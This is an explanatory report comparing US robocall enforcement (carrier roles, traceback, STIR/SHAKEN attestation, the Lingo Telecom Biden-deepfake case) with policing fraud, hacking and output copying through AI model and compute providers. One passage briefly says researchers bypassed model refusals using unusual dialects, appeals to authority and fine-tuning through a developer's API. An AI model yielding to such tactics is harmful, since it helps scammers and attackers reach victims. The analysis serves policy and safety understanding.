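# What telecom fraud enforcement teaches about policing misuse of AI services

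## How do a phone call and an AI request reach their target, and who could stop them?

Telephone fraud is the use of calls or text messages to trick people out of money or personal information. Much of it comes by robocall, a call that plays an artificial or prerecorded voice and is usually dialed by a machine. Phone companies cannot simply block all robocalls, because some are legitimate, such as those from schools announcing closures or pharmacies saying that a prescription is ready. Americans received about 4.2 billion robocalls in April 2026, roughly 13 per person, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026), an overview for members of Congress.

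Fraudsters usually rent access to phone networks rather than own them. Their calls cross the equipment of several companies, any of which could in principle refuse to carry them. For about a decade, regulators in the United States and elsewhere have tried to make those companies block these calls. Companies that sell access to AI models, or rent out the chips that run them, now face a similar demand because some of their customers use these services to harm other people.

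Phone carriers and AI companies are both intermediaries because they carry or process other people's traffic. Governments have used intermediaries to enforce rules before. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of airlines, which must check passengers' identities and turn some of them away, and banks, which must keep records and act against illicit payments. How far the lessons of telephone enforcement apply to AI depends on what each company handling a call or request can see and shut off.

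### One scam call, carrier by carrier

Suppose a man calls a pensioner in Ohio, pretending to be from a bank's fraud department, and makes the bank's number appear on her screen. Displaying a number that the caller has no right to use is called spoofing.

His call enters the network at an originating provider, here a small company that sells phone service over the internet. *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a May 2026 proposal from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone companies, would define the originating provider as the carrier that places a customer's outgoing call onto the network using its own facilities. No other carrier on the route knows as much about the man. The originating provider has whatever name and payment details he gave, knows which numbers he displays, and can count his calls. It can turn him away at sign-up or disconnect him later.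 If he bought his service from a reseller, however, the originating provider may know only the reseller. On internet-protocol networks, the originating provider also signs the call by attaching a digital record of its own name, the calling number and how well it knows its customer.

Intermediate providers then carry the call from the company that originates it to the company that delivers it. Each one knows which company handed it the call and which company takes it next, and it can read the routing data, but it has no dealings with the caller. It can refuse traffic from an upstream provider that keeps sending bad calls. "Upstream" means nearer to the caller, and "downstream" means nearer to the person called. FCC rules already require every carrier to take reasonable steps to know its upstream provider, a duty the industry calls KYUP. Originating providers have a matching duty towards their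 own customers, called KYC (know your customer).

If the man works from abroad through a foreign phone company, his call enters the United States through a gateway provider, the US-based intermediate carrier that takes the call directly from a foreign carrier. About 90% of all robocalls appear to start inside the United States, the Congressional Research Service reports, but a large share of the illegal ones, perhaps most, start overseas. For those calls, the gateway provider is the first company that a US regulator can easily reach.

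The terminating provider delivers the call. The pensioner is its customer, so it is the carrier most likely to hear if she loses her savings. It checks the signature, runs the call through software that looks for suspicious patterns, and decides whether to let it ring, label it "spam likely" or block it. It knows only what the companies before it chose to pass on about the man.

A suspect call usually passes through four or more providers and sometimes nine or ten, according to *For Providers*, a guide from USTelecom, the trade association that runs the official tracing scheme. FCC figures published in about 2022 show an average of 6.1 providers per traced call, up from 4.6 in 2019. No company sees the whole route, so investigators find the source by starting with the terminating provider and asking each carrier in turn who handed it the call, a procedure called traceback. The FCC's *Advanced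 Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2025) says the agency could not identify the originating or gateway provider without traceback.

The routing data also don't include what the man says once she picks up, which is what one would most like to know. A carrier can learn that a number is false or that a customer dials faster than a person could, but it can't tell from the signature whether the call is a scam.

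Several companies could have stopped him, each on different evidence. In its *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the FCC said it thinks the originating provider is best placed to do so, because it can screen customers before they make any calls. That view fits what each carrier knows. But a caller refused by one provider can try another, and the FCC's register listed 10,872 voice providers in April 2026. Transaction Network Services, a firm that commented on the agency's plans, warned that bad actors look for the entry points with the weakest protections.

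### One abusive AI request

Suppose the same man asks an AI model for a better script in fluent, friendly English, with fifty variants for different banks.

He could go straight to a model provider, a company that runs a model and sells access to it. More likely, he types into an app that another firm built on the model. The app sends requests to the model and receives the output through an interface called an API. Each request includes an API key, a long secret string that identifies the account to bill but not the person making the request. If the app has a million users, all their requests may arrive under one key, and if somebody steals the key, the thief's requests look like the owner's.

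The app's operator can see the man's login and what he typed. The model provider can see the app's account, how many requests it sends, and the text of the request and the answer, because its model reads the request and writes the answer. The provider can have the model refuse, filter the output with separate software, or slow down or close the app's account.

A cloud company may also sit between the customer and the developer. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, for example, resell access to models that other firms developed. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) reports that the cloud company has its own rules of use, which do not quite match the developer's, and that its contracts with developers are private, so outsiders cannot tell whose rules apply to a given customer. In spring 2024, Amazon alone distributed models from seven developers, whose rules differed a good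 deal. Klyman found little evidence at the time that cloud companies had built the tools to enforce each developer's policy separately.

At the lowest layer, a compute provider rents out the chips on which customers train or run models. Heim and colleagues list what such companies routinely collect: names, billing addresses, card details and internet addresses, along with the hardware each customer orders, the hours of use, the power it draws and the traffic between machines. A provider can probably use these records to tell a large training run from the everyday running of a model. Its service is normally designed so that it cannot inspect the customer's code or data. It can easily cut off an account, but in 2024 it could not single out one misbehaving model without looking inside the customer's workload. Heim and colleagues were concerned with very large customers who might train dangerous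 systems. Generating a scam script, by contrast, takes a few seconds on a chip that serves thousands of other people, and a power reading would not reveal it.

The man could also use an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement. Telephony has no real counterpart to this. Of the 30 developers that Klyman studied, 12 released their main models as open weights, and they have few ways to see how those models are used. If the man rents chips to run such a model, the compute provider is the only one of these intermediaries left, and if he runs it on his own machine, there is none.

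### What people misuse AI models for

The companies' rules are a fair guide to what worries them. Klyman counted 127 distinct prohibitions in the 30 policies as they stood in April 2024. Four kinds of misuse matter most for a comparison with telephone fraud.

- **Fraud.** The policies commonly forbid scams, spam and impersonation. Eleven Labs, which makes synthetic voices, forbids tricking people into giving up passwords, a rule that Klyman thinks may be aimed at scams with cloned voices.
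- **Hacking.** Here the customer wants malicious software or help with breaking into computers.
- **Influence campaigns.** These are organised efforts to sway opinion with false or disguised material. Twenty-six of the 30 policies ban misinformation or disinformation, more than ban child sexual abuse material (21), which Klyman takes as a sign that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to harm. Five developers also restricted automatic posting. AI21 Labs, for instance, wanted a human involved before any text went to a site where more than 100 people might see it.
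- **Bulk copying of outputs.** A customer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a rival model on the answers. Six policies banned training on outputs outright and another 16 banned using the model to build a competing service.

Bulk copying differs from the other kinds of misuse because it harms the model provider itself. A phone company that carries a scam call loses nothing directly when the victim pays.

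### Where the two chains part company

The roles line up only roughly.

| Position | Phone call | What it sees and can do | AI request | What it sees and can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller closest to the abuser | Reseller, if there is one | The caller's identity and payment; can refuse him | App or reseller, if there is one | The user's login and text; can refuse him |
| Company that puts the service into effect | Originating provider | Its direct customer, the numbers shown, call volumes; can disconnect | Model provider | The account or key, request volumes, the text of request and answer; can refuse, filter or close the account |
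| Company in between | Intermediate or gateway provider | Routing data and the neighbouring carriers; can refuse a neighbour's traffic | Cloud marketplace, if there is one | Its own customer's account and usage; can close the account |
| Company that serves the victim | Terminating provider | The signature, patterns of incoming calls, the victim's complaints; can label or block | None | Nothing |
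| Supplier of the machinery | The carriers themselves, on networks they own or lease | As above | Compute provider | Identity, billing and hardware use, normally not content; can cut off the account |

The empty cell in the fourth row matters most. A phone call ends at the victim, who is a customer of the last carrier to handle it. The answer to an AI request goes back to the person who asked, and whatever he does with it happens elsewhere, on a phone network, on a social media site or inside a company's computers. The model provider therefore has no customer who would complain about the misuse.

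A January 2024 case involved both chains. Two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, voters got calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice encouraged them not to vote. The caller ID showed the number of a local political operative who had nothing to do with the calls. According to the FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025), the agency pursued Steve Kramer, who was behind the calls, and Lingo Telecom, the carrier that had vouched for the caller ID. The AI software's role ended when it produced the audio file, which then reached voters over the phone network.

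A model provider does, however, have an advantage over a carrier because it handles the content itself. It can see that a customer has asked for fifty ways to impersonate a bank, while a carrier sees a number and a duration. But a request for a friendly letter about a frozen account looks much the same from a bank as from a thief, so seeing the text is not enough to establish its purpose.

A single AI company can also hold several roles. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, note that OpenAI is a research lab, a model provider and a chatbot operator, and that some cloud companies also train models and distribute apps. Phone carriers change roles too, but the FCC assigns the role call by call, so a company may originate one call and pass on another. An AI company can be the app, the model provider and sometimes the owner of the chips for the same request. This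 makes the culprit easier to find because no information gets lost between companies. But it also means that no neighbouring company has a duty to ask difficult questions, and KYUP relies on that duty. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, identify a related gap and suggest that record-keeping duties might extend to technology companies that use their AI chips only in-house.

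Other requests pass through several parties. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes a chain of developer, deployer and user in which no single party controls all of it. It concludes that putting the full legal burden on any one of them would make that party responsible for things it can't know about or control. This description fits well when the man uses an app that buys from a cloud marketplace, but much less well when he types into a chatbot that the model provider runs itself.

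Cen and colleagues, like most people who write about supply chains, call the chip maker "upstream" and the end user "downstream". Phone companies use the words the other way round, with the person who starts the traffic furthest upstream. The telephone usage is handier for tracking abuse, because going upstream always leads towards the culprit.

### US telephone law in outline

American law first restricted callers and gradually extended to carriers. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act, enacted on 20 December 1991, restricts automatic dialling and artificial or prerecorded voices, in most cases unless the person called has consented. In February 2024 the FCC confirmed that "artificial" includes AI-generated voices.

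The Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, in force since the president signed it in December 2010, prohibits spoofing, or knowingly transmitting misleading caller ID, "with the intent to defraud, cause harm, or wrongfully obtain anything of value". The intent requirement allows harmless spoofing, such as when a doctor calls from home and displays the practice's number.

The TRACED Act of 30 December 2019 made illegal robocallers easier to punish. The FCC no longer had to issue a warning before proposing a fine (a "forfeiture"), and it had four years instead of one to act on intentional violations. The Act also led to the rules on signing caller ID, which the FCC issued in March 2020 and which bound large carriers from the end of June 2021, and it required the FCC to designate a private group to run tracebacks. In 2021 the FCC added the Robocall Mitigation Database, a register in which each carrier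 describes what it does against illegal calls. Carriers may accept calls only from companies on the register, so removing a company effectively expels it from the US phone network.

In 2025 and 2026 the carriers became the main target. The FCC removed providers from the register in two large batches in August 2025. In April 2026 it sought comment on a list of details that originating providers would have to collect from customers. In May it proposed detailed know-your-upstream-provider (KYUP) duties, including gathering information about upstream carriers and acting on signs of trouble. FCC chairman Brendan Carr summed up the approach by saying that "every provider touching a call must know who it is doing business with".

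The FCC has also tightened access to phone numbers. New rules require internet-phone companies to make additional national-security certifications before they can obtain US numbers directly (Telecompaper, *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*). In November 2026, the FCC voted to bar China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from obtaining numbers directly (Mack, 2026, *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*).

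## Why did phone companies carry fraudulent calls, and do AI providers have the same reasons?

Phone companies carried fraudulent calls partly because the carriers that let the calls onto the network earned money from them, and partly because US law long discouraged carriers further along the route from refusing anyone's calls. The revenue per call is tiny, but it explains much about who tried to stop the fraud and who didn't.

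### What a scam call earns

Fifty years ago a long-distance call within the United States cost 25 to 50 cents a minute, and phone companies rounded every call up to the next full minute. At 25 cents, a million short calls would have cost $250,000. Wholesale rates for calls to US mobile phones have since fallen below a cent a minute, according to the FCC's *Robocalls and Transmission of Misleading or Inaccurate Caller Identification Information* (2025), an annual report to Congress. The FCC takes these prices from a 2020 affidavit by an executive of USTelecom, an industry trade group.

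Carriers also began to compete on billing increments, with some charging in six-second steps instead of rounding up to the minute. Most people hang up on a robocall almost at once, so this cut the price of a typical robocall by as much as 90%. Many small internet-phone companies started up to carry "dialer traffic", the trade's term for very large numbers of very short calls. Robocallers often use foreign firms of this kind, which the FCC describes as running on thin margins with few staff, rented servers, online sign-up and virtual offices. New providers are easy to start, and the industry's tracing group identified 275 of them in 2024 and 270 in 2023.

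A million six-second calls add up to 100,000 minutes, which would earn the originating provider $1,000 at one cent a minute. The actual revenue is lower, because the wholesale rate is below a cent and charges start only when somebody answers. The provider must also pay the next carrier out of that revenue.

In *Written Testimony of David Frankel, CEO, ZipDX LLC*, Frankel (2019) showed a US Senate committee how a hypothetical robocaller makes money. The robocaller places 200,000 calls a day. One call in a thousand reaches somebody who presses 1 to speak to an agent, and a quarter of those 200 people fall for the pitch and pay about $100 each. Over 20 working days the robocaller collects $100,000. He spends about $20,000 on ten agents and $8,000 on phone calls, which leaves him with roughly $70,000. The originating provider passes on perhaps half of the $8,000 and keeps the other $4,000.

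These figures are one executive's rough estimates. They work out to $2,000 per million calls, twice the ceiling above, presumably because his calls last longer than six seconds. By his estimates, victims lose $25 for every dollar the provider keeps.

The phone industry as a whole makes very little money from illegal robocalls. Frankel estimated that a provider originating a hundred million robocalls a month could make $50,000 to $100,000 a month in profit, and that thirty such firms would account for all the illegal robocalls in the country at the time. Their combined profit would have been $18 million to $36 million a year. Americans reported losing $948 million to scam calls in 2024, according to NCLC's *Letter to JEC* (2025), an account of the problem's causes by two attorneys at the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group. The comparison is rough because the years don't match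 and many victims never report their losses, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.

### The duty to complete calls

A carrier that refused suspicious calls also ran a legal risk. The Communications Act requires carriers' practices to be "just and reasonable", and the FCC had long held that blocking calls was generally neither. It repeated this in *Establishing Just and Reasonable Rates for Local Exchange Carriers* (2007), which said that, with rare exceptions, no carrier may "block, choke, reduce or restrict traffic in any way". The FCC was concerned that if carriers could refuse one another's traffic, callers could never be sure of getting through, even in an emergency.

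That ruling arose from a dispute between carriers over charges, not from fraud. Long-distance carriers had to pay local carriers for every minute they delivered to them, and they complained that some local carriers were inflating the bill by partnering with chat lines and conference-call services that attracted large numbers of calls. The local carriers accused some long-distance companies of blocking calls to those numbers. The FCC told the long-distance companies to file complaints about the charges instead of blocking calls.

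So at least some carriers were apparently willing to test the ban on blocking when the calls cost them money. But those calls were easy to identify because they all went to known numbers, whereas a scam call can go to anyone.

The FCC relaxed the duty in stages, after an industry group called the Robocall Strike Force asked in 2016 when a carrier could lawfully block a call it believed to be illegal. Rules published in the Federal Register (2018) let carriers block calls that showed an invalid or unused number. Carriers could also block calls that showed a number its owner used only for incoming calls, such as a tax-office line, if the owner had asked them to. A carrier that blocked any other call might still be liable.

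The FCC's *Advanced Methods To Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls, Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2019) confirmed that carriers could block calls by default, based on any reasonable analysis of calling patterns, as long as customers could opt out. In July 2020 the FCC added two protections from liability. One covered terminating providers whose software blocked a wanted call by mistake, if the software considered signed caller ID. The other covered carriers that refused all traffic from an upstream provider because it had failed to deal with illegal calls within 48 hours of an FCC warning. Until shortly before then, the FCC had authorized carriers to block only particular calls, not all of a provider's traffic. By 2026 its rules required some blocking.

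The old duty is a fair explanation for the caution of carriers in the middle and at the end of the route, but a much weaker excuse for the originating provider, which could have acted. In 2019, before the FCC created the two protections, Frankel told the senators that an originating provider could slow down a customer's calls, limit the numbers the customer displayed or end the service. Contracts between carriers already generally prohibited illegal calls.

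### When screening pays

Whether a provider wants to act depends on a simple sum. It has a financial reason to screen a customer when

*pF* + *R* > *M* + *C*

Here *p* is the chance that a regulator catches the provider serving a fraudster, *F* is the fine, *R* is the expected cost of a damaged reputation, *M* is the margin the customer would bring in, and *C* is the cost of screening.

In the example of a million six-second calls, *M* is $500 if the provider keeps half of the $1,000. If a proper check costs $100, the expected fine and the reputational loss must together exceed $600 for the check to be worthwhile. For a provider with no reputation to protect and a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fined, the fine would have to exceed $600,000.

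That calculation still understates the cost of screening, because the provider does not know beforehand which customer is the fraudster. If one new customer in fifty is dishonest, the provider must pay for fifty checks to find him, and *C* rises to $5,000, ten times the margin. The fine would now have to exceed $5.5 million. These numbers are invented, but they help show how careless and complicit providers differ. A careless provider mostly saves the cost of checks, while a complicit one already knows who its customer is, so it would learn nothing from checks and carries the calls for the margin. NCLC blames complicit providers for most scam calls, and counts those that take care not to know as complicit.

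Whether scam calls are profitable depends on a carrier's place in the route. People who get these calls complain to their own phone company, and the FCC put the cost of handling each complaint at more than ten dollars. A hundred complaints would therefore cost the terminating provider as much as the provider at the other end earned from the million calls. Frankel called robocalls "terrible" for the largest carriers for this reason. Intermediate carriers don't much like them either, since a twenty-second call ties up equipment that could carry a twenty-minute one.

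So the carrier that knows the caller best has the least reason to stop him. Complicit providers make things worse by mixing scam calls with lawful reminders and debt-collection messages. NCLC points out that lawful callers get angry when a carrier labels their calls as spam, so terminating carriers may block less than they could.

Intermediate carriers ought to solve this problem by refusing to deal with the worst originating providers, and Frankel expected in 2019 that they would become wary of them. The evidence since then is mixed at best. The FCC's May 2026 proposal cites an analysis by Frankel's company, ZipDX, in which 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls examined and 45 for 90%, so the culprits are evidently not hard to find. Yet, according to an NCLC filing in the same proceeding, carriers kept accepting scam calls from a provider called SK Teleco after they had learned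 from repeated tracebacks where the calls came from. The FCC says the wish to increase revenue deters some providers from making even the most basic checks on the companies they buy traffic from.

### Accomplices or victims?

Some companies think no checking rule can overcome this conflict of interest. Numeracle, which sells identity checks on callers, told the FCC that originating carriers cannot be trusted to vet the people who pay them, because they "are compensated based on traffic volume, not traffic integrity." Numeracle would gain if the FCC gave the vetting to outside firms, but its description of how carriers earn money matches other accounts.

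Carriers and their allies disagree. INCOMPAS (2026), a trade body whose members include phone carriers, defends the FCC's existing rule, which requires "affirmative, effective measures" against illegal callers but lets each provider choose its measures. The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE) argues that originating providers are best placed to judge their own customers because they can watch accounts and traffic as they change, and that they already have market incentives to do so.

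The argument about incentives has some merit. The FCC accepts that blocking software may treat a call as more suspect if its originating provider is a steady source of unwanted robocalls. Calls from the honest customers of a carrier with a bad record could then go unanswered or arrive with a spam label, and a hospital or a bank would not tolerate that for long. But this pressure works only on carriers that have such customers. A company that depends on dialer traffic has hardly any to lose, and the people who receive the calls have never heard of it. ICLE's argument describes the better carriers and Numeracle's describes the worse ones. The FCC (2026) sides with neither when it says that "some" originating providers "do not do enough".

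Carriers also say that fraudsters deceive them. In February 2025 the FCC proposed a fine of nearly $4.5 million against Telnyx, an internet-phone company. Telnyx replied that a "sophisticated bad actor" had got past its controls once, briefly. Telnyx had an interest in saying so, but no check catches everyone. Fines encourage a provider to screen only to the extent that screening reduces the fines it can expect. If a careful carrier that gets fooled pays the same as one that never screened, a larger fine mainly makes the whole business less attractive. Regulators therefore have to be able to tell a poor check from a good check that failed, which is hard from outside.

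### The same sum for AI misuse

AI companies have much more freedom to refuse customers than phone carriers had. When Klyman reviewed AI developers' rules in 2024, they had no equivalent of the carriers' duty to complete calls, and they alone decided what counted as acceptable use.

Model providers are paid more like phone carriers, since they usually charge API customers by the amount of text that the model reads and writes. But most fraud earns them even less than it earns a carrier, and no model provider needs the money. A fraudster buys phone calls in volume but needs little text to improve a script. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens (the word fragments in which providers count text), fifty scam letters of 300 tokens each would bring in 15 cents. The FCC reports that Steve Kramer paid someone $150 to make the fake Biden recording for the New Hampshire calls, but that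 was the price of the finished recording, not the AI company's share.

When the misuse damages the provider itself, we add that damage as *D*, and the condition becomes *pF* + *R* + *D* > *M* + *C*. The entries below are inferences from how these services earn money.

| Misuse | What the abuser pays | What the provider itself loses | Likely reason to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk copying of outputs | Possibly a lot, since copying takes huge numbers of requests | Sales to a rival trained on its answers | Self-interest |
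| Stolen computing time | Nothing, or money that the provider may have to refund | The use of its chips | Self-interest |
| Fraud | Usually cents | Almost nothing, unless someone links the fraud to the model | Fear of penalties or bad publicity |
| Hacking | Little for one script, more for long automated work | Little, unless the attack becomes public or hits the provider | Fear of penalties or bad publicity |
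| Influence campaigns | Little to moderate | Political trouble if someone exposes the campaign | Reputation |

Copying is the clearest example of why a provider's decision to cut off an account doesn't depend on margin alone. The copier may be one of the provider's best-paying accounts, but the provider still has good reason to cut it off because a cheap rival could take far more business than the account brings in. When computing time is stolen, the provider has no margin to lose by stopping the theft. Phone companies guard against the same kind of loss. Frankel noted that the small providers serving robocallers demand payment in advance, an effective check on customers that protects only the providers themselves.

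If the sum is right, we would expect AI companies to work harder against copying and theft than against fraud and hacking. The evidence for this is thin. Klyman found in 2024 that developers rarely disclosed how they enforced their policies, so outsiders could not compare how many accounts they closed or how many staff they assigned for each kind of misuse. The wording of the policies is only indirect evidence. Bans on copying or competing services were slightly more common than explicit bans on child sexual abuse material, but this does not show that developers cared more about competition, because all 30 policies also banned illegal content in general.

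A long list of bans is not much evidence of effort either. Developers of open-weight models banned an average of 24.5 uses, compared with 20 for developers of closed models. One of Klyman's explanations is that developers give up less by banning a use when they usually can't enforce the ban. Another is that many open-weight developers copy a standard licence with a long list of restrictions. Revenue can also influence the wording. In January 2024 OpenAI reportedly deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses to allow partnerships with armed forces.

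The expected penalty was low when Klyman wrote. Neither the EU's AI Act nor US companies' voluntary commitments required developers to enforce their own policies. China was stricter. Its 2023 rules required providers to warn, restrict or cut off users who broke the law. Developers could also try to pass liability on to users. Meta's Llama licence, for example, required users to cover the company against claims arising from their use of the models. Such a clause may deter a corporation with a legal department, but it will not deter a scammer.

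AI developers, however, have put real effort into preventing harm to outsiders. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to refuse direct requests for illicit advice, and Meta trained Llama 2 to avoid helping with crimes such as theft and human trafficking. Small phone carriers that depend on dialer traffic have no comparable record. Reputation is one likely reason for the difference. People who read about a harmful chatbot answer usually learn which company made the chatbot, but hardly anyone learns which carrier originated a scam call.

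Another reason may be that looking into who a customer is and what he does with the answers costs an AI company money each time, as it does a phone carrier. Training a model to refuse certain requests is a one-time expense, and the refusals then apply to every customer at little extra cost. AI companies will therefore probably spend much more readily on refusals and filters than on investigating individual accounts. That makes fraud harder to stop, because it often can't be recognized from the text alone.

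Refusals also fail. By 2024 researchers had got around them with unusual dialects and appeals to authority, and had removed them by training a model further through the developer's own API. Klyman concluded that even developers of closed models probably could not enforce their policies in many cases. Developers can say, as Telnyx did, that a clever customer fooled them. Closer monitoring would catch more abuse, but the company must then read more of what its honest customers write, and it can drive away researchers who test models by trying to break them. In one survey Klyman cites, none of seven major developers fully exempted such researchers from its rules. These drawbacks also belong in *C*, and for an AI company they may matter more than the price of an identity check.

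## Did caller ID authentication stop fraudulent calls?

Caller ID authentication has not stopped fraudulent calls, but it has made it easier to identify the carriers that let them in. Large US carriers have had to sign the caller ID on the calls they originate since the end of June 2021. Five years later, only about half of calls arrive with a signature, and the carriers with the most robocalls in their signed traffic give nearly all of their calls the highest rating. The problem lies with the originating provider, which decides what to vouch for and is paid by the caller, rather than with the cryptography.

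### How a carrier signs a call

The US system is called STIR/SHAKEN, after two sets of technical standards, Secure Telephone Identity Revisited (STIR) and Signature-based Handling of Asserted information using toKENs (SHAKEN). When the man pretending to be from the bank calls the pensioner in Ohio, his originating provider adds a short signed record to the set-up message it sends along the route before her phone rings. The record contains the provider's name, the calling number and a letter (A, B or C) called the attestation. According to the FCC's May 2026 proposal, the letter indicates how much the provider knows about its customer and his right to the number. The record also includes the number called and the time, so nobody can copy it onto a different call.

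The provider signs the record with a private key, which is a long secret number. The terminating provider checks the signature with a matching public key, which it downloads from an address sent with the call. If someone changed the phone number in transit, the check fails. If the check succeeds, the terminating provider knows which company signed the record and can feed the letter into its blocking software.

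Anyone can make a pair of keys, so the terminating provider also needs to know whose key it is using. It relies on a certificate, a file in which a trusted company confirms that the key belongs to a particular carrier. An industry body, the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA), sets the rules for certificates. A contractor, iconectiv, applies those rules and gives approved carriers a credential called an SPC token. With that credential, a carrier can get certificates from any of the 11 certification authorities approved as of April 2026. Certificates expire, and to get a new one a carrier must show that it still holds the credential.

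The credential is not hard to get. A carrier needs a current revenue form on file with the FCC, an industry company code and an entry in the Robocall Mitigation Database. The FCC points out that none of these requirements tests whether the carrier is a legitimate business. For 2026, STI-GA (2026) set its yearly fee at $450 for the smallest carriers and $97,500 for the largest. The provider in the earlier example kept about $500 from a million six-second robocalls, enough to cover the smallest fee.

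### What the letters vouch for

A carrier may give a call an A if it originated the call, can identify its customer, and has "established a verified association" between that customer and the number. If it meets the first two conditions but not the third, it may give only a B. Calls get a C when the carrier has no relationship with the caller, such as when a gateway provider takes a call from abroad.

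None of these conditions concerns what the caller intends to do. If the man rents a US number from his provider in his own name and displays it truthfully, his call qualifies for an A, even though he is about to claim that he works for the pensioner's bank. By giving the call an A, a company that the pensioner has never heard of promises that the number isn't spoofed. The FCC (2025) conceded in October that authentication often does not let people know who is calling.

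An honest caller may even get a lower letter than the fraudster. Many businesses get their numbers from one carrier and place their calls through another. The second carrier did not assign the number and normally has no direct way to check that the business may use it, so the call should get a B under the standard. The FCC calls this a "knowledge gap" and suspects that bad actors exploit it.

The rules also give carriers a lot of discretion. Under the technical standard, "service provider policy" determines what gives a customer a legitimate right to a number. The only risk the standard mentions for a lax carrier is that it may lose its reputation, and, as we have seen, carriers that depend on dialer traffic have little reputation to lose. ZipDX, David Frankel's company, gave the FCC evidence that some carriers choose too high a letter to make calls look trustworthy, while others choose too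 low a letter to attract less scrutiny, presumably because a C suggests that the call comes from another carrier's customer.

### How many calls arrive signed

The best regular figures come from TransNexus, which sells software for signing calls and blocking robocalls and collects data from hundreds of carriers that use its products. In July 2026, 54.3% of the calls these carriers received from other companies had a signature, the highest share in more than five years of counting, according to its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from July 2026* (2026).

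That average combines very different rates. Industry estimates have put the share of signed calls at about 85% for traffic between the largest carriers and about 20% for smaller ones. The large carriers mostly connect to each other over internet-protocol links, which can carry the signature. Older telephone networks can't carry it, so a signed call that crosses even one of them loses its signature and does not regain it on returning to a modern network.

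The FCC counts these older networks among the most serious obstacles to caller ID authentication. Much of the industry agreed when the agency collected evidence for its 2025 report on how well the system works, which the law requires every three years. TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy* counts eight responding organizations that said older segments undermine authentication and five that complained of undeserved A's. The FCC also suspects that some providers deliberately send calls over old networks to remove the signature.

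Formal exemptions explain less of the gap than they used to. By December 2025 only two hardship extensions remained, according to the FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Performs Required Evaluation of STIR/SHAKEN Implementation Extensions* (2025). One is for providers that cannot obtain the signing credential. But companies that resell service without their own network equipment have no duty to sign calls, and the FCC believes some carriers interpret the definitions in its rules to exclude themselves.

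### Are signed calls safer?

On average, yes. The TransNexus figures for July 2026 show how often carriers used each letter and how many of the calls were robocalls.

| Attestation | Share of all calls received | Robocalls among calls with this letter |
|---|---|---|
| A | 33.7% | 1.7% |
| B | 6.2% | 5.2% |
| C | 8.1% | 8.7% |

(The three shares add up to 48%, and TransNexus does not explain why this is less than 54.3%.)

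A call with a C was therefore about five times as likely to be a robocall as a call with an A. That is much more useful to blocking software, which weighs many clues at once, than to a person deciding whether to pick up. Out of every thousand calls received, about six were robocalls with an A, three with a B and seven with a C, so more than a third of these signed robocalls had the top mark. TransNexus counts robocalls, not frauds, so the table does not cover scammers who dial by hand.

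The average looks good partly because most callers are honest. Among the ten carriers with the highest share of robocalls in their signed traffic, 98.6% of calls had an A-level attestation and none had a B. A terminating carrier that trusted every A would therefore trust nearly all calls from the carriers it should worry about most.

Other figures support this, but most come from firms and trade groups with something to gain. Numeracle, which sells identity checks, told the FCC that 48% of illegal calls have an A. The American Bankers Association looked at 12,900 calls that illegally showed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and found that more than half had an A or a B. Including the Bs makes this sound worse than it is, because a carrier that gives a call a B has not vouched for the number, so a B on a spoofed call may be correct.

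Calls from invalid numbers provide a more telling test, because no customer can have a right to such a number, so an A is wrong almost by definition. Transaction Network Services, which supplies call-screening software, reported that in the first half of 2025 certain top-tier carriers gave an A to about 8% of their calls from invalid numbers, while other carriers gave one to 57%. This is vendor data too. The 8% figure suggests that the problem isn't confined to dishonest companies, since it is high for carriers with legal departments and reputations to protect.

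### What traced calls add

The Industry Traceback Group runs the official scheme for tracing suspect calls to their source. TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025*, a summary of what the group told FCC staff, reports that the originating provider had signed the call in 65% of tracebacks in 2025. For 2024, the Industry Traceback Group (2025) reported that the signer and the originating provider were the same company in 55% of cases. If the two figures measure the same thing, the increase is real progress, because investigators can use the originating provider's signature to go straight to the company that sold the service.

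But the group also found about 75 tracebacks in 2025 in which a call from a spoofed number was signed with an A. In about 1,000 others, a carrier further along the route had signed with an A or a B, although the standard reserves those letters for the carrier that originates the call. Sometimes the company that signed the call was not on the route. A few providers signed with revoked certificates, which any terminating carrier could have detected by checking.

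These figures are best read as a list of ways the system fails, not as rates for phone calls in general. The group traces only suspect calls, chosen from samples and outside reports, and 75 tracebacks could represent a handful of calls or millions.

The FCC's 2025 triennial report is more favourable. It credits the signatures with deterring spoofing, helping tracebacks and giving blocking software better information. It also acknowledges that carriers give improper attestations, which can lead the software to block or label the wrong calls. Both judgements seem fair. A false A-level attestation helps a bad call get through and makes honest ones slightly less informative.

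### The Lingo Telecom case

The best-documented false A-level attestations are those on the fake Biden calls of January 2024. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, ordered the calls from Voice Broadcasting. Voice Broadcasting used the equipment of Life Corporation, a firm under the same ownership, and Life passed calls to Lingo Telecom, which put them onto the public network. Voters received 9,581 calls, of which Lingo originated 3,978. The caller ID showed a number belonging to the household of a former chair of the New Hampshire Democratic Party, who was then running a write-in campaign for Biden.

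Lingo gave all 3,978 calls an A. The FCC's notice of a proposed fine, *Lingo Telecom, LLC* (2024), recounts how the company's explanation changed. In February 2024 Lingo said that a switch had "inadvertently" signed the calls that way. In March it said that it had verified the number through its contract with Life. Its evidence was a one-page form from July 2021, which Lingo had drafted. Life had ticked a box on the form to certify that it would identify its own customers and had a verified association with the numbers they used. Based on that form, Lingo gave an A to all of Life's calls for two and a half years.

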